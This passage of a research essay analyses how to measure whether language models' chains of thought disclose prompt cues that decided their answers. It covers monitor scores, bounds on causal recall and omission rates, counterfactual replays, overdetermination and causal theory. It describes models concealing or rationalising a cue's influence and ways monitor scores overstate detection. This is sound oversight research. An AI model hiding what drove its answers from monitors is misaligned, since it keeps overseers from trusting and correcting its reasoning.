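In the blood-cell example, if the line changes 10 runs in 100 from B to another answer, it must change 40 others to B for the number of B answers to rise from 30 to 60. In that case, the line decided 40 of the 60 B answers, or two-thirds.

A cue that the model distrusts could easily lead it to reject an option it would otherwise have chosen. In the insulin question from the August 2026 replication, DeepSeek-R1 argued against using the leaked grading code before following it. In another run, the same suspicion could lead it to reject the code's answer. Answer rates also provide some evidence of this effect. The accuracy of Ferreira and colleagues' maths model fell by 3.2 points when the prompt suggested the correct answer. Unless the fall was noise, the suggestion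 stopped the model from giving that answer in at least 3.2% of runs.

A fall of this kind can refute monotonicity, but monotonicity can fail even when the rate rises, because a cue that moves many runs toward the cued answer may still move a few away from it. The claim that the cue decided at least R of the answers does not require monotonicity. Claims about the exact share do, and so does defending a model on the ground that the cue decided no more than R.

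### A score that allows for the base rate

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a way to score written reasoning without labelling individual answers. The researchers sample each prompt repeatedly with and without the cue, rather than relying on a single run at temperature zero. A second language model, the monitor, then judges from each run whether the cue influenced the answer. The monitor always gets the same instructions, which say the cue was present even when it was not, so that only the tested model's output differs.

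Ideally, the score would be the share of decided answers that the monitor flags. Since nobody knows which answers those are, Guan and colleagues set a minimum standard. The cue decided at least R of the cued answers, so a useful monitor should flag at least that many. If T is the share of cued answers that it does flag, then:

score = min(1, T/R)

With the professor's line, R is 50%. A monitor that flags 40% of the B answers scores 0.8, and one that flags 50% or more scores 1. Guan and colleagues penalise monitors that flag everything by multiplying this score by a second factor, based on how rarely the monitor flags uncued runs and cued runs that did not end in the cued answer.

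They say that the minimum holds "under monotonicity", but by this they mean only that p1 is at least as high as p0, which is a weaker condition than Tian and Pearl's. Their diagram includes a case in which the cue moves some runs away from the answer and more runs toward it, and the minimum holds there too.

Guan and colleagues give the example of a four-option question. Without a hint, the model guesses evenly among the options and picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, which brings the rate to 85%. R is therefore (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%, but they put the share attributable to the hint at 0.80/0.85, or 94%. Their figure includes runs in which the model followed the hint but would have guessed the same option without it, so the hint was not decisive in those runs. If following the hint is independent of what the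 model would have guessed, R is exactly the share of hinted answers for which the hint was decisive.

Other researchers soon adopted the score. *OwlSight* (2026) uses it to evaluate a monitor, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* calls the capped ratio the "monitorability score". Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, use it to test whether training models to reason more briefly hides what influenced them. They find that the training mostly preserves the score, except when it compresses the reasoning very heavily.

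The score depends on how many cued answers the monitor flags, not on which ones. Suppose a monitor flags a random half of the B answers in the blood-cell example and nothing else. It scores 1, although it catches only about half of the answers that the professor's line decided. With a weaker cue, a score of 1 is very easy to reach. If a cue raises the rate from 30% to 31%, R is about 3%, and a monitor that flags one cued answer in 25 scores 1.

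### How many decided answers the monitor caught

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, call the quantity that really matters causal recall. It is the share of answers truly decided by the cue in which the monitor detects the cue's influence. They prove that the capped score is only an upper bound on it, and they derive a matching lower bound:

max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, T/R)

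The proof divides the cued answers into those that the cue decided and those that would have been the same without it. The cue decided at least a fraction R of the cued answers, and the monitor flags a fraction T of the cued answers. Even if the cue decided every flagged answer, the monitor flags at most T/R of the decided answers.

The lower bound comes from the worst case, in which the cue decided all the answers that the monitor did not flag. These amount to 1 − T, so the monitor missed at most (1 − T)/R of the answers the cue decided and caught at least 1 − (1 − T)/R, or (T + R − 1)/R. If the cue decided more than the minimum share R, both T and 1 − T are divided by a larger number. This lowers the highest possible catch rate and raises the lowest, so both bounds still hold.

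Suppose that, of the 60 B answers in the blood-cell example, the monitor flags 30 and the professor's line decided 30. Causal recall could be anywhere from 0%, if the two groups don't overlap, to 100%, if they are the same 30 answers.

The proof does not require monotonicity. Fu and colleagues also show that every value between the bounds is possible, by constructing for each one a mixture of run types that reproduces all the observed rates of answers and flags. Even unlimited data of this kind would therefore not narrow the range. The exception is when the base rate is zero. R is then 1, the cue decided every cued answer, and causal recall equals T.

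Guan, Xie and Baker of OpenAI released a research note, *Beyond g-mean²*, on 20 October 2026. According to Fu and colleagues, it derives upper and lower bounds equivalent to theirs. Fu and colleagues derived their bounds independently and had put code for the lower bound online six days before the note's release.

Causal recall equals the upper bound if the cue never steers a run away from the cued answer and the monitor never flags an answer that the cue did not decide. Guan and colleagues found some evidence that such false flags are rare. They wrote test cases in which a model mentions the cue but gives the cued answer for other reasons, and their monitor seldom flagged them. However, written examples may be easier to judge than real reasoning. Chua and Evans also found that models sometimes credit a cue when their answer has not switched, and even a monitor that reads these responses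 correctly will flag them. T/R is therefore probably too high in many studies, and so is Chen and colleagues' chance-corrected score, for the same reason.

### Bounds on the omission rate

An accusation of concealment concerns the decided answers that the monitor did not flag. Their share is 1 minus causal recall, so the omission rate among decided answers lies between:

max(0, 1 − T/R) and min(1, (1 − T)/R)

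Here T is the measured disclosure rate among cued answers, assuming that the monitor reads the text correctly.

| Measured disclosure T | R = 0.5 | R = 0.7 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60–100% | 71–100% | 78–89% |
| 50% | 0–100% | 29–71% | 44–56% |
| 80% | 0–40% | 0–29% | 11–22% |

If a cue's attributable share is 0.5, a disclosure rate of 50% gives no information about concealment, because the model might disclose the cue every time it is decisive, or never. If the attributable share is 0.9, the same disclosure rate puts the omission rate between 44% and 56%.

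A study can still be useful when the attributable share, R, is low. Suppose R is 0.5 and 20% of the cued answers disclose the cue. Then out of every 100 cued answers, the cue decided 50 and at most 20 of those disclose it, so the model omitted the cue from at least 60% of the answers that the cue decided. For the rates to prove that a model usually omits a deciding cue, T, the share of cued answers that disclose the cue, has to be less than half of R.

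The raw omission rate, 1 − T, always lies between the bounds, so the answer rates alone can show how far off it could be but not that it is wrong. When neither bound has reached 0% or 100%, the distance between them is p0/(p1 − p0), the base rate divided by the total effect. This distance is 10 percentage points at p0 = 5% and p1 = 55%, but 60 points at p0 = 30% and p1 = 80%, although the total effect is 50 points in both cases. A researcher who wants a precise omission rate therefore gains more from a low base rate than from a better monitor.

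### When the bounds move apart

The choice of bound can change the conclusion about a method. Fu and colleagues used three training methods to teach three openly available models to describe the role of cues in their reasoning. They compared each model before and after training on twelve tasks, with three monitors. One score multiplies the upper bound on causal recall by the share of cued runs without the target answer that the monitor correctly does not flag. The other score uses the lower bound instead.

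Averaged over the tasks, the upper score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26. But on one task, logic questions with an answer cue, Qwen3.5-4B's upper score rose by 12.45 points after one kind of training while its lower score fell by 6.22. The range of possible values widened at both ends, so the monitor may have been catching either more or fewer of the answers the cue decided than before.

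A fall in the attributable share alone can produce this pattern. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of cued answers before and after training, while R falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The upper bound rises from 67% to 86%, and the lower bound falls from 56% to 43%. The cue matters less after training, either because the model follows it less often or because it reaches the cued answer more often without it. Someone who saw only the upper bound would wrongly conclude that the model had become more open about the cue.

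Some of the gains are too large for this explanation. For Mistral Small 3.2 after reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, the range moved from 37–46 to 62–76. The two ranges do not overlap, so the combined score rose, apart from sampling error. Fu and colleagues caution that this does not prove an increase in causal recall, because the score also includes how the monitor treats runs that missed the target.

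The reward used for reinforcement learning raises a separate problem because it penalised runs for not crediting the cue even if they would have given the same answer without it. A run earned four points if it gave the target answer and its reasoning credited the cue, and lost two if it gave the target answer without crediting the cue. Causal recall does not penalise false credit either, since a model that credited the cue in every cued answer would have a perfect score.

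One example shows how this could happen. A model has to choose the main selling point for an app that collects user data but is marketed as privacy-friendly. The cue is a warning that downloads and the user's promotion may suffer if the description doesn't highlight privacy. All the model versions shown promoted privacy, but the monitors attributed the answer to this pressure in 1 of 12 judgments of the original model's reasoning and in all 36 judgments of the trained models' reasoning. The clearer reasoning is an improvement if the pressure decided the answer. But the prompt already presents the app as privacy-friendly, so a model could easily have promoted privacy without the pressure.

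Small samples add to the uncertainty. For each random seed, Fu and colleagues drew eight runs per prompt with the cue and eight without it. If the true base rate is 10%, all eight uncued runs will miss the cued answer 43% of the time. The estimated base rate is then zero and the two bounds coincide, so the result looks exact. OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) uses 30 runs, which reduces that chance to about 4%. Noise can also make a cue with no effect appear to have one, so the paper filters out weak effects.

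### Replaying the random draws

Chatzi and colleagues' replay method seems to offer a way around the bounds. It repeats a run with the same random numbers but a different prompt, so each cued run has a definite uncued counterpart from which a researcher can read Y0.

To say that a cue decided an answer is to make a claim about what that particular run would have done without the cue. A replay tests this by changing the prompt and keeping the run's random draws, whereas a fresh run changes both. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* similarly distinguishes intervening on a model from asking how a given text would have turned out under the intervention. The Gumbel method also has counterfactual stability, meaning that a replay replaces a token only if the new prompt raises some other token's probability relative to the original token's. When Chatzi and colleagues changed single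 words in responses to 2,000 prompts, the replayed continuations stayed closer to the originals than freshly sampled ones did.

Suppose the model answers the blood-cell question with a single token and only ever picks A or B. The professor's line raises the probability of B from 30% to 60%. Because B becomes more likely and A less likely, the method guarantees monotonicity here, meaning that no run that gave B without the line can switch to A when the line is added. The method therefore shows that the line decided exactly half of the B answers given with it, and identifies which ones.

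But this result depends on the sampler. Suppose a sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives each option a range of numbers, starting with the most probable option. Without the line, A gets the numbers up to 0.7 and B gets the rest. With the line, B is more probable, so it gets the numbers up to 0.6. No number produces B in both cases, so replaying any B answer with the same number but without the line would give A. By that test, the line decided every B answer. A user could not tell the two samplers apart from their answers, however many runs they collected.

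Beckers (2025) centres an objection to the Gumbel approach on this point in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. In one of his examples, two deterministic models produce identical answer rates, yet the probability that the outcome would have been absent under the other input is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The input in his example does not raise the rate of the outcome. When an input does raise it, Tian and Pearl's lower limit rules out a probability of 0. Requiring counterfactual stability does not determine the probability either, because many models satisfy it and they can give different counterfactuals.

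Beckers rejects the alternative of replaying the sampler that the computer actually used. Samplers often take their random numbers from incidental details such as the time of day, so the answer to "what would the model have said without the cue?" could change if someone added "and on a Wednesday" to the question. He argues that the intended meaning of a language model is a set of probabilities, and that the draws should be treated as truly random. On this view, a researcher can find out what the model might have answered without the cue by running the uncued prompt again, whatever happened in the original run.

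On this view, at positive temperature, there is a 70% probability that an uncued run would have given an answer other than B, but there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the line decided a particular B answer. The table compares this probability with the two replays for a model that chooses between two options.

| Way of finding the uncued answer | p0 = 30%, p1 = 60% | p0 = 30%, p1 = 30% | p0 = 2%, p1 = 60% |
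|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel replay | 50% | 0% | 97% |
| Replay with the sorting sampler | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Fresh uncued run | 70% | 70% | 98% |

*Share of cued answers for which the cue counts as decisive.*

The middle column shows a serious problem with using fresh runs to assign blame. A cue that leaves every probability unchanged would count as decisive for 70% of the cued answers, because another draw might have come out differently. Beckers proposes his method for describing what a model might have answered, not for settling disputes about concealment. He objects to stability using a similar case, in which changing the input leaves 1,000 outputs equally likely and stability forces the counterfactual output to match the original. In a dispute about what influenced a model's answer, that result seems right, since the input made no difference.

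Fresh runs would also make the raw omission rate correct for each question. A new draw is independent of the original run's text, so the cue would be equally likely to count as decisive whether or not the reasoning disclosed it. But this independence is also why fresh runs can count a cue as decisive when it had no effect.

The Gumbel replay has the opposite bias, towards finding that the answer would have stayed the same without the cue, and so that the cue did not decide it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model produced. In the blood-cell example, a fresh uncued run gives B 30% of the time, but the replay of a run that ended in B gives B 50% of the time.

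Long reasoning further weakens the case for the replay, because stability is guaranteed for only one token at a time. When Chatzi and colleagues changed the name of a story's heroine from Lyra to Maeve, the replayed story began identically but then diverged, ending in a reunion instead of regret. In a long chain of thought, a cue that alters one early sentence changes the probabilities for every later token. The replayed random numbers then apply to different text, so a run that gave B without the cue may not give B with it. Sampling only from the most probable tokens, which is common practice, removes the guarantee even for a single token.

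A replay can still be useful if the researcher names the sampler and presents the result as conditional on it. Holding the random numbers fixed can also help estimate the total effect by reducing the number of runs needed to compare two conditions. Fu and colleagues' causal recall has a definite value only once the researcher chooses how to pair runs.

The choice matters much less when the base rate is low. In the last column of the table, all three methods attribute at least 97% of the cued answers to the cue. Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple-choice ones because a model rarely gives the cued answer to an open-ended question by chance.

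## When several causes would each have produced the answer

A high base rate is a problem even when chance plays no part. Suppose the model answers the blood-cell question at temperature zero, its computation repeats exactly, and the red-cell count alone is enough to make it answer B. It then answers B with or without the professor's line, so the line is not decisive. But when the line is in the prompt, the model may still base its answer on it and not use the red-cell count.

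The answer in this example is overdetermined, which means that two or more causes are present and each would have produced it without the others. Two cues can also overdetermine an answer. Suppose a researcher removes the red-cell count from the question, so that the model answers A on its own, and then adds both the professor's line and an answer key in the metadata that marks B. Either cue alone is enough to make the model answer B. If the researcher deletes only one, the model still answers B because of the other, so by this removal test neither cue decided the answer. But if the researcher deletes both, the model goes back to A.

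### Removing one copy of a fact

Current models often keep an answer when one of its sources is removed. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four models about long documents that state the same fact more than once, for instance in a chart and again in a sentence. They gave each model six pages that included both copies. When they masked only the copy that the benchmark lists as the source, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they masked every copy they knew of.

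For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, removing one copy made no difference, but removing every copy made the answer wrong. Random masks of the same size changed far fewer answers. The researchers tested only 25 to 32 answers per model and chose them because a second copy was available, so the figures don't show how common redundancy is in general.

Yuan and colleagues note that masking one copy shows whether the model needed that copy, and masking all of them shows whether the answer depended on the fact. No combination of masks shows which copy the model read. The same limit applies to the professor's line and the answer key.

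Removal tests are more informative when the cues disagree. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports how often removing a step of a model's reasoning changed its answer on synthetic tasks with different amounts of redundancy. In three of the four models, the rate was generally higher, at 28% to 35%, for reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. The fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, changed its answer at least 66% of the time on every task, even when the review was a single word. The degree to which redundancy hides a step's effect therefore depends on the model as well as the prompt.

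Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have the same difficulty. They often switch off one component at a time, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this systematically misses components whose effects others duplicate. He recommends also activating a component where it is normally inactive to see whether the behaviour appears. He concedes that the effects of components usually add up, so that each one is measurable, and that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination inside a large language model.

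### When one cause gets there first

In the earlier question with the red-cell count and the professor's line, the model would answer B even without the professor. In symmetric overdetermination, the model might work through the red-cell argument and also give weight to the professor's opinion, with either being enough for B. Or it might defer to the professor immediately and never do the medical reasoning that would have led it to B anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts and prevents the other from acting.

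Deleting the professor's line leaves the answer at B in both cases, but the difference matters for judging a chain of thought that mentions only the red-cell count. If both causes acted, what the model wrote is true but incomplete. If the model only deferred to the professor, the medical argument played no part in producing the answer and was added afterwards as a justification. A third possibility is that the model ignored the professor, in which case its account leaves out nothing relevant.

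Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several ways to identify causes that the removal test misses. The main ones assume that the circumstances fix the outcome, so they are easiest to apply to a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. They can be applied to the question without the red-cell count, where either the professor's line or the answer key alone is enough for the model to answer B.

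### Lewis and chains of dependence

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, says that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. An answer depends on a decisive cue in this way. For Lewis, dependence is enough for causation but is not required, because a cause can also act through a chain of events in which each depends on the one before it.

Suppose the model defers to the professor and never uses the key. The causal chain runs from the professor's line to a deferential step in the model's reasoning, and then to B. The step clearly depends on the line, but it is less clear that B depends on the step, since without it the model might have used the key and answered B anyway. Lewis replies to objections of this kind that removing the middle event doesn't remove the first one. Here, the professor's line would still be in the prompt and would still keep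 the model from using the key, so without the step the model would not answer B.

That reply works only if the line itself keeps the model from using the key. If the model uses the key whenever it hasn't yet settled on an answer, it would give the same answer without the deferential step. The answer then doesn't depend on that step, and the chain breaks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about pre-emption later led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically.

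Lewis's 1973 account of causation is little help when both cues act side by side. Read literally, it counts neither cue as a cause, because removing either one alone would not change the answer. Lewis left such cases out because he had no firm opinion about them to test a theory against.

### Wright's sufficient sets

Courts have to decide these cases. If two people each negligently start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed, then under the removal test neither person caused the loss. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) defends a test he calls NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a factor contributed to a result if some set of conditions actually present was enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without that factor.

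The question, the model and the professor's line are together enough to produce B without the key, but the question and the model alone are not. The line therefore contributed to the answer, and by the same reasoning so did the key.

In pre-emption, by contrast, one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, and Wright counts only the first as a cause. A fire can destroy a house only if it arrives while there is something left to burn, and the second fire arrived too late. Similarly, if the model settled on B before it used the key, the set of conditions that included the key was incomplete, and only the professor's line contributed.

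The test also covers causes that are too weak to matter alone. In one of Wright's cases, 26 mill owners each discharged a small amount of sewage into a creek, and together they ruined the land downstream. No single discharge was enough to do the damage, and probably none was necessary. The black-square hint in the August 2026 replication, which marked ten examples, is similar. Suppose any seven squares are enough to sway the model. One square alone would not change the answer, and neither would removing one of the ten. But each square belongs to a set of seven that would be too small without it, so all ten contributed.

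Wright tightened the wording of his test after technical objections from two philosophers of law, Fumerton and Kress. In *Causation and the Law* (2001), they describe his analysis as the most successful and influential recent work in the area. The test now requires a factor to be necessary for the set to be sufficient. If belonging to the set were enough, the pink ribbon in a fire-starter's hair could count as a cause of the fire.

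### Halpern and Pearl's changed circumstances

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the removal test but allow a researcher to run it under changed circumstances. In outline, a factor is an actual cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the result both occurred.
2. Under some change to the other factors, the result disappears when the factor does. With the factor in place, the result must survive that change, even if the researcher also resets any of the steps leading to it to what they actually were.
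3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

To test the professor's line, we can remove the key. The model then answers B with the line and A without it, and removing the key does not interfere with the line's own effect. The line is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the key. Halpern and Pearl reach the same conclusion about two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, when either match alone would have burned it down.

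To handle pre-emption, the description of the case needs a variable that shows which cause produced the answer. Here that variable is whether the model followed the key, which it does only if the key is in the prompt and it hasn't already deferred to the professor. In the actual run, it did not follow the key. The answer depends on the key only if the researcher removes the professor's line. But condition 2 also allows the researcher to reset "the model followed the key" to its actual value, false. The model then no longer answers B even though the key is still in the prompt, so the key fails the test, whereas the professor's line passes.

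Halpern and Pearl compare such a variable to evidence in a murder trial, where the side a bullet entered can show who fired it. The obvious evidence about a language model is its chain of thought, but the reliability of that chain is the very point in dispute. Better evidence has to come from tests that intervene in the reasoning, such as resampling partial chains, as *Thought Branches* does.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows fewer changes, since a researcher may hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. The key was in the prompt, so it stays there when the researcher removes the line, and the model still answers B. Under this definition, the cause is the pair of cues, and each cue is only part of it.

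| Account | Either cue is enough and both act | Either cue is enough but the professor's line acts first | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Lewis | Neither, read literally | The line, if the chain holds | Both |
| Wright | Both | The line | Both |
| Halpern and Pearl | Both | The line | Both |
| Halpern's stricter version | The pair, with each cue a part | The line | Both |

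*Which cue counts as a cause of the answer B.*

### Do these tests admit too many causes?

If a test for causation allows any change to the circumstances, almost anything can look like a cause. In a standard example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. Survival would have depended on the antidote if the coffee had been poisoned, so Halpern and Pearl's definition makes the bodyguard a cause of the survival. The same problem could arise in a cue study. Suppose the prompt tells the model to ignore any hint that favours A, there is no such hint, and the model answers B. If there had been a hint, the instruction might have kept the model at B, and the definition would then make the instruction a cause of B.

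In another example, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory. But if a third candidate also runs and gets no votes, those two voters become causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because their choice would have mattered in some imagined redistribution of the votes.

Halpern's stricter version no longer counts the losing voters as causes. Under it, the bodyguard's action is not a cause by itself either, although the antidote and the absence of poison together still are. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls the original definition's clash with intuition a serious defect and instead repairs it by adding assumptions about what usually happens. A researcher could then dismiss a circumstance such as poisoned coffee unless it is at least as normal as what occurred. This helps with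 the examples, but it requires judging what is normal, and people may disagree about that for an unusual prompt.

Wright accepts a broad list of causes and treats blame as a separate question. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, point out that people usually cite as causes only the contributing conditions that seem most significant in the context. They argue that courts should first determine what contributed to an injury and then decide how far someone is responsible for it. When deciding responsibility, courts can limit liability because the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway.

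This division suits cue studies because, by Wright's test, the wording of the question and the instruction to choose one option also contributed to B, and nobody expects a chain of thought to list them. Whether the model should have disclosed a contributing cue depends on what readers need to know. If the cue only contributed, a critic can say that the model relied on it. To say that the model would have answered differently without it, the critic must show that the cue was decisive.

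A cue that contributed to an answer can matter even if the model would have given the same answer without it. For example, if a model copies an answer key on questions it could have solved, this suggests it may also copy on harder questions, where the key may decide the answer or may be wrong.

### Two cues in four conditions

With two cues, a researcher can run all four combinations instead of just adding or removing one cue. Suppose that in many sampled runs, the model gives the cued answer at these rates:

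| | No answer key | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| No professor's line | 5% | 90% |
| Professor's line | 90% | 92% |

Removing the professor's line from the prompt that contains both cues lowers the rate by 2 points, from 92% to 90%. Adding it to the prompt that contains neither cue raises the rate by 85 points, from 5% to 90%. Averaging the line's effect over the two orders in which the cues could be added gives (85 + 2)/2, or 43.5 points. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things.

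The 2-point figure describes the prompt the model actually received, so it is the one to use when asking whether the line decided the answer there. With the 90% from the key alone as the base rate, Tian and Pearl's limits put the share of cued answers that the line decided between 2% (2/92) and 11% (10/92). The 85-point figure shows how strongly the line acts when nothing else points to B, so it is the one to use when asking whether professors' opinions sway the model. It gives almost no information about how many answers the line decided when the key was also present.

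The average splits the cues' combined effect of 87 points equally between them. It is a Shapley value, which averages what a factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values to attribute a model's output to the documents it received. The removal test, by contrast, gives duplicates almost no credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that removing one AI agent from a team has no effect if an identical agent can cover for it, whereas a reasonable allocation gives the two equal credit.

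But deleting a cue never changes the rate by 43.5 points, and the figure is not the probability that the line decided an answer. It also depends on how many other cues are present. If a third, equally strong cue leaves the rate at 92%, each cue's share falls to 29 points, although the model may treat the professor's line exactly as before. Yuan and colleagues saw credit divided in this way with a related method. When a document contained a second copy of a fact, the original received about a third of the score it would typically get as the only copy.

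Removing both cues tests whether they mattered at all. The rate of B answers falls from 92% to 5%, so the pair decided at least 95% of the cued answers (87/92), although removing only the professor's line would have changed at most 11%. If each run has a definite outcome in all four conditions, most of the cued answers were overdetermined. At most 5% of runs give B with neither cue, 10% don't give it with only the line, 10% don't with only the key and 8% don't with both. Even if these groups don't overlap, they cover only 33% of runs. In the other 67%, the model would give B with either cue or with both, but not without a cue. These runs make up at least 73% of the cued answers (67/92).

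The rates do not show whether both cues acted in those runs or whether one pre-empted the other. Testing every combination also quickly becomes impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each added cue and reaches 1,024 with ten. Masking all known duplicates at once takes fewer runs and tests whether an answer depends on any of them.

### When both factors are needed

Two factors can also produce an answer together when neither would do it alone. Suppose the question includes the red-cell count again but not the key, and the model usually needs both the count, as an argument for B, and the professor's encouragement. It gives B in 5% of runs with neither, 8% with either one alone and 90% with both. Removing either one from the runs with both lowers the rate by 82 points. Each factor was therefore decisive in at least 91% of the B answers in those runs (82/90), so both were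 decisive in at least 82% of them.

Removing each factor on its own lowers the rate by amounts that add up to 164 points, but removing both lowers it by only 85. An answer can have two decisive factors, so their effects are not shares of a total. Finding that the professor's line was decisive doesn't show that the medical argument was a pretence.

If the model's reasoning cites only the red-cell count, it names one decisive factor and omits another, the professor's line. Halpern and Pearl say that when a forest fire needs two matches to start, citing one only prompts a further "How come?" When either match would have been enough, they consider one a reasonable explanation. By that standard, the reasoning should include more when both factors are needed. Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete, which rightly treats the red-cell count as a real factor but doesn't excuse leaving out the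 professor's line.

Cue studies could easily misread such cases because they vary only the cue. A cue that moves a model towards a defensible option will often work together with an argument for that option. Removing the red-cell count as well would show whether the answer also depended on the argument in the chain of thought.

### Answers that never switch

An overdetermined answer is the same with and without the cue. Tests that count only answers that switch when the cue is added therefore exclude it, even if the model used the cue and didn't disclose it. For example, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning only among switches. Such tests exclude many answers when the cue is correct, because a capable model often reaches the right answer without help.

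Selecting by removal has had a similar effect on a benchmark of questions about documents. Its makers masked one part of a page at a time to find which part the answer depended on, and filtered out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues checked a set of questions and found that the benchmark kept 68% of those without a second copy of the relevant fact but only 37% of those with one. They did not have the filtering records, so they report this only as an association.

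Leaving out redundant cases is correct if the omission rate is meant to cover only answers that the cue decided, but it is a mistake to read that rate as how often a model omits cues it used. Suppose a model uses a cue in 100 answers. The cue decides 40 of these and is redundant in the other 60. If the model mentions the cue in 20 of the 40, the omission rate for decisive cues is 50%. The rate across all 100 answers also depends on the redundant cases. It is 32% if the model mentions the cue in 48 of those 60, and 74% if it mentions the cue in only 6.

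A model that has a good argument for B may not mention the professor, or it may cite the professor's agreement as extra support. Without further tests, nobody can tell whether the published rate overstates or understates hidden use.

Extending the count to unchanged answers would not be enough, because the judges' rules may not suit them. Young tells the judges that a chain of thought does not count as faithful if it mentions the hint only to verify it independently. That rule is reasonable when the answer really switched, since the model did not reach the hinted answer without help. But when an answer is overdetermined, a chain of thought that works out B and adds that the professor agrees may accurately describe two sufficient causes.

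Changing the prompt can at least show whether a redundant cue can influence the model. A researcher can delete the red-cell count and see whether the professor's line still produces B, or keep the count and have the professor favour C. If the model switches to C, the professor's opinion probably also has some influence when it favours B. But the model may check an opinion more carefully when it disagrees with it, so a model that rejects C could still have answered B because the professor did.

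## Looking for the cue's effect inside the reasoning

Comparing final answers leaves out everything that happens between the prompt and the answer. If the blood-cell model answers B with and without the professor's line, we can't tell from the answers whether it deferred to the professor or relied on the red-cell count. If its answer changes, the change may be due to chance. The written reasoning and the network's internal states come from the disputed run itself, so they might be better evidence. Researchers have looked for the cue's effect there by continuing unfinished reasoning without the cue, by swapping chains of thought between prompts, and by copying internal states from one run into another.

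### Continuing the reasoning without the cue

The clearest example of continuing unfinished reasoning is *Thought Branches*, from October 2025. Its subject was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model, which answered MMLU questions 100 times as they stood and 100 times with a line saying that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the line raised the rate of the cued answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each one, they picked by hand a chain of thought that ended in the cued answer and didn't mention the professor. They then did the following:

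1. Cut the chain of thought off after its first sentence.
2. Paste that sentence under the same question, with the professor's line removed.
3. Let the model continue from there 100 times and record the answers.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

The base rate is how often the model gives the cued answer with none of the reasoning pasted in. If the rate of cued answers jumped from 30% to 90% when one sentence was added, that sentence would be the turning point of the reasoning. If the rate stayed near the base rate almost to the end, most of the text would have had little effect on the answer.

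The rate usually climbed gradually. The prompt no longer contained the professor's line, so only the pasted text could have raised the rate. The text was also plausible enough that the model didn't immediately correct it.

Part of this climb would appear even if the line had no effect, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the cued answer. Suppose a model answers B in 30% of uncued runs, and its first sentence leaves the chance of B at either 50% or 10%, with equal probability. Of the runs that end in B, five in six began with a sentence that left the chance at 50%. Averaged over the runs that end in B, the chance of B rises from 30% to 43% after one sentence, even though none of these runs included a cue.

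A stronger test would paste in cued chains regardless of the answer they reached. Subtracting the base rate from the average rate of B after a given number of sentences would then give the effect the cue has had through the text up to that point.

In this experiment, the evidence that the professor's line mattered comes from comparing 100 runs with it to 100 runs without it, so it applies to each question as a whole rather than to any single run. A question would qualify if the line raised the rate from 30% to 42%, even though the attributable share R would be only 29%. The silent chain picked for that question could easily come from a run that would have ended in the same answer without the line.

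### Many small pushes

*Thought Branches* calls this pattern "nudged reasoning". As it reasons, a model makes many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to go back and check. A cue can slightly bias many of them. In the full set of runs, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint.

Small influences on many choices can add up to a large effect. Suppose the reasoning on the blood-cell question involves ten choices, and the model answers B if at least seven of them favour B. Each choice favours B half the time without the professor's line and 60% of the time with it. The rate of B then rises from 17% to 38%, so the line decided at least 55% of the B answers. But removing the line's influence on one choice would lower the rate by only 2.5 percentage points, so a researcher who tested the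 choices one at a time could conclude that the line hardly mattered.

Nudging makes it harder to show from the text that the model concealed the cue's effect. The model might have written any sentence in a nudged chain without the cue, so a judge may find no false step. *Thought Branches* contrasts nudging with post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes an argument for it. As evidence for nudging, it cites the finding that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. This suggests that hints rarely override the model's reasoning, but rationalisation could still explain some of the few answers that do change.

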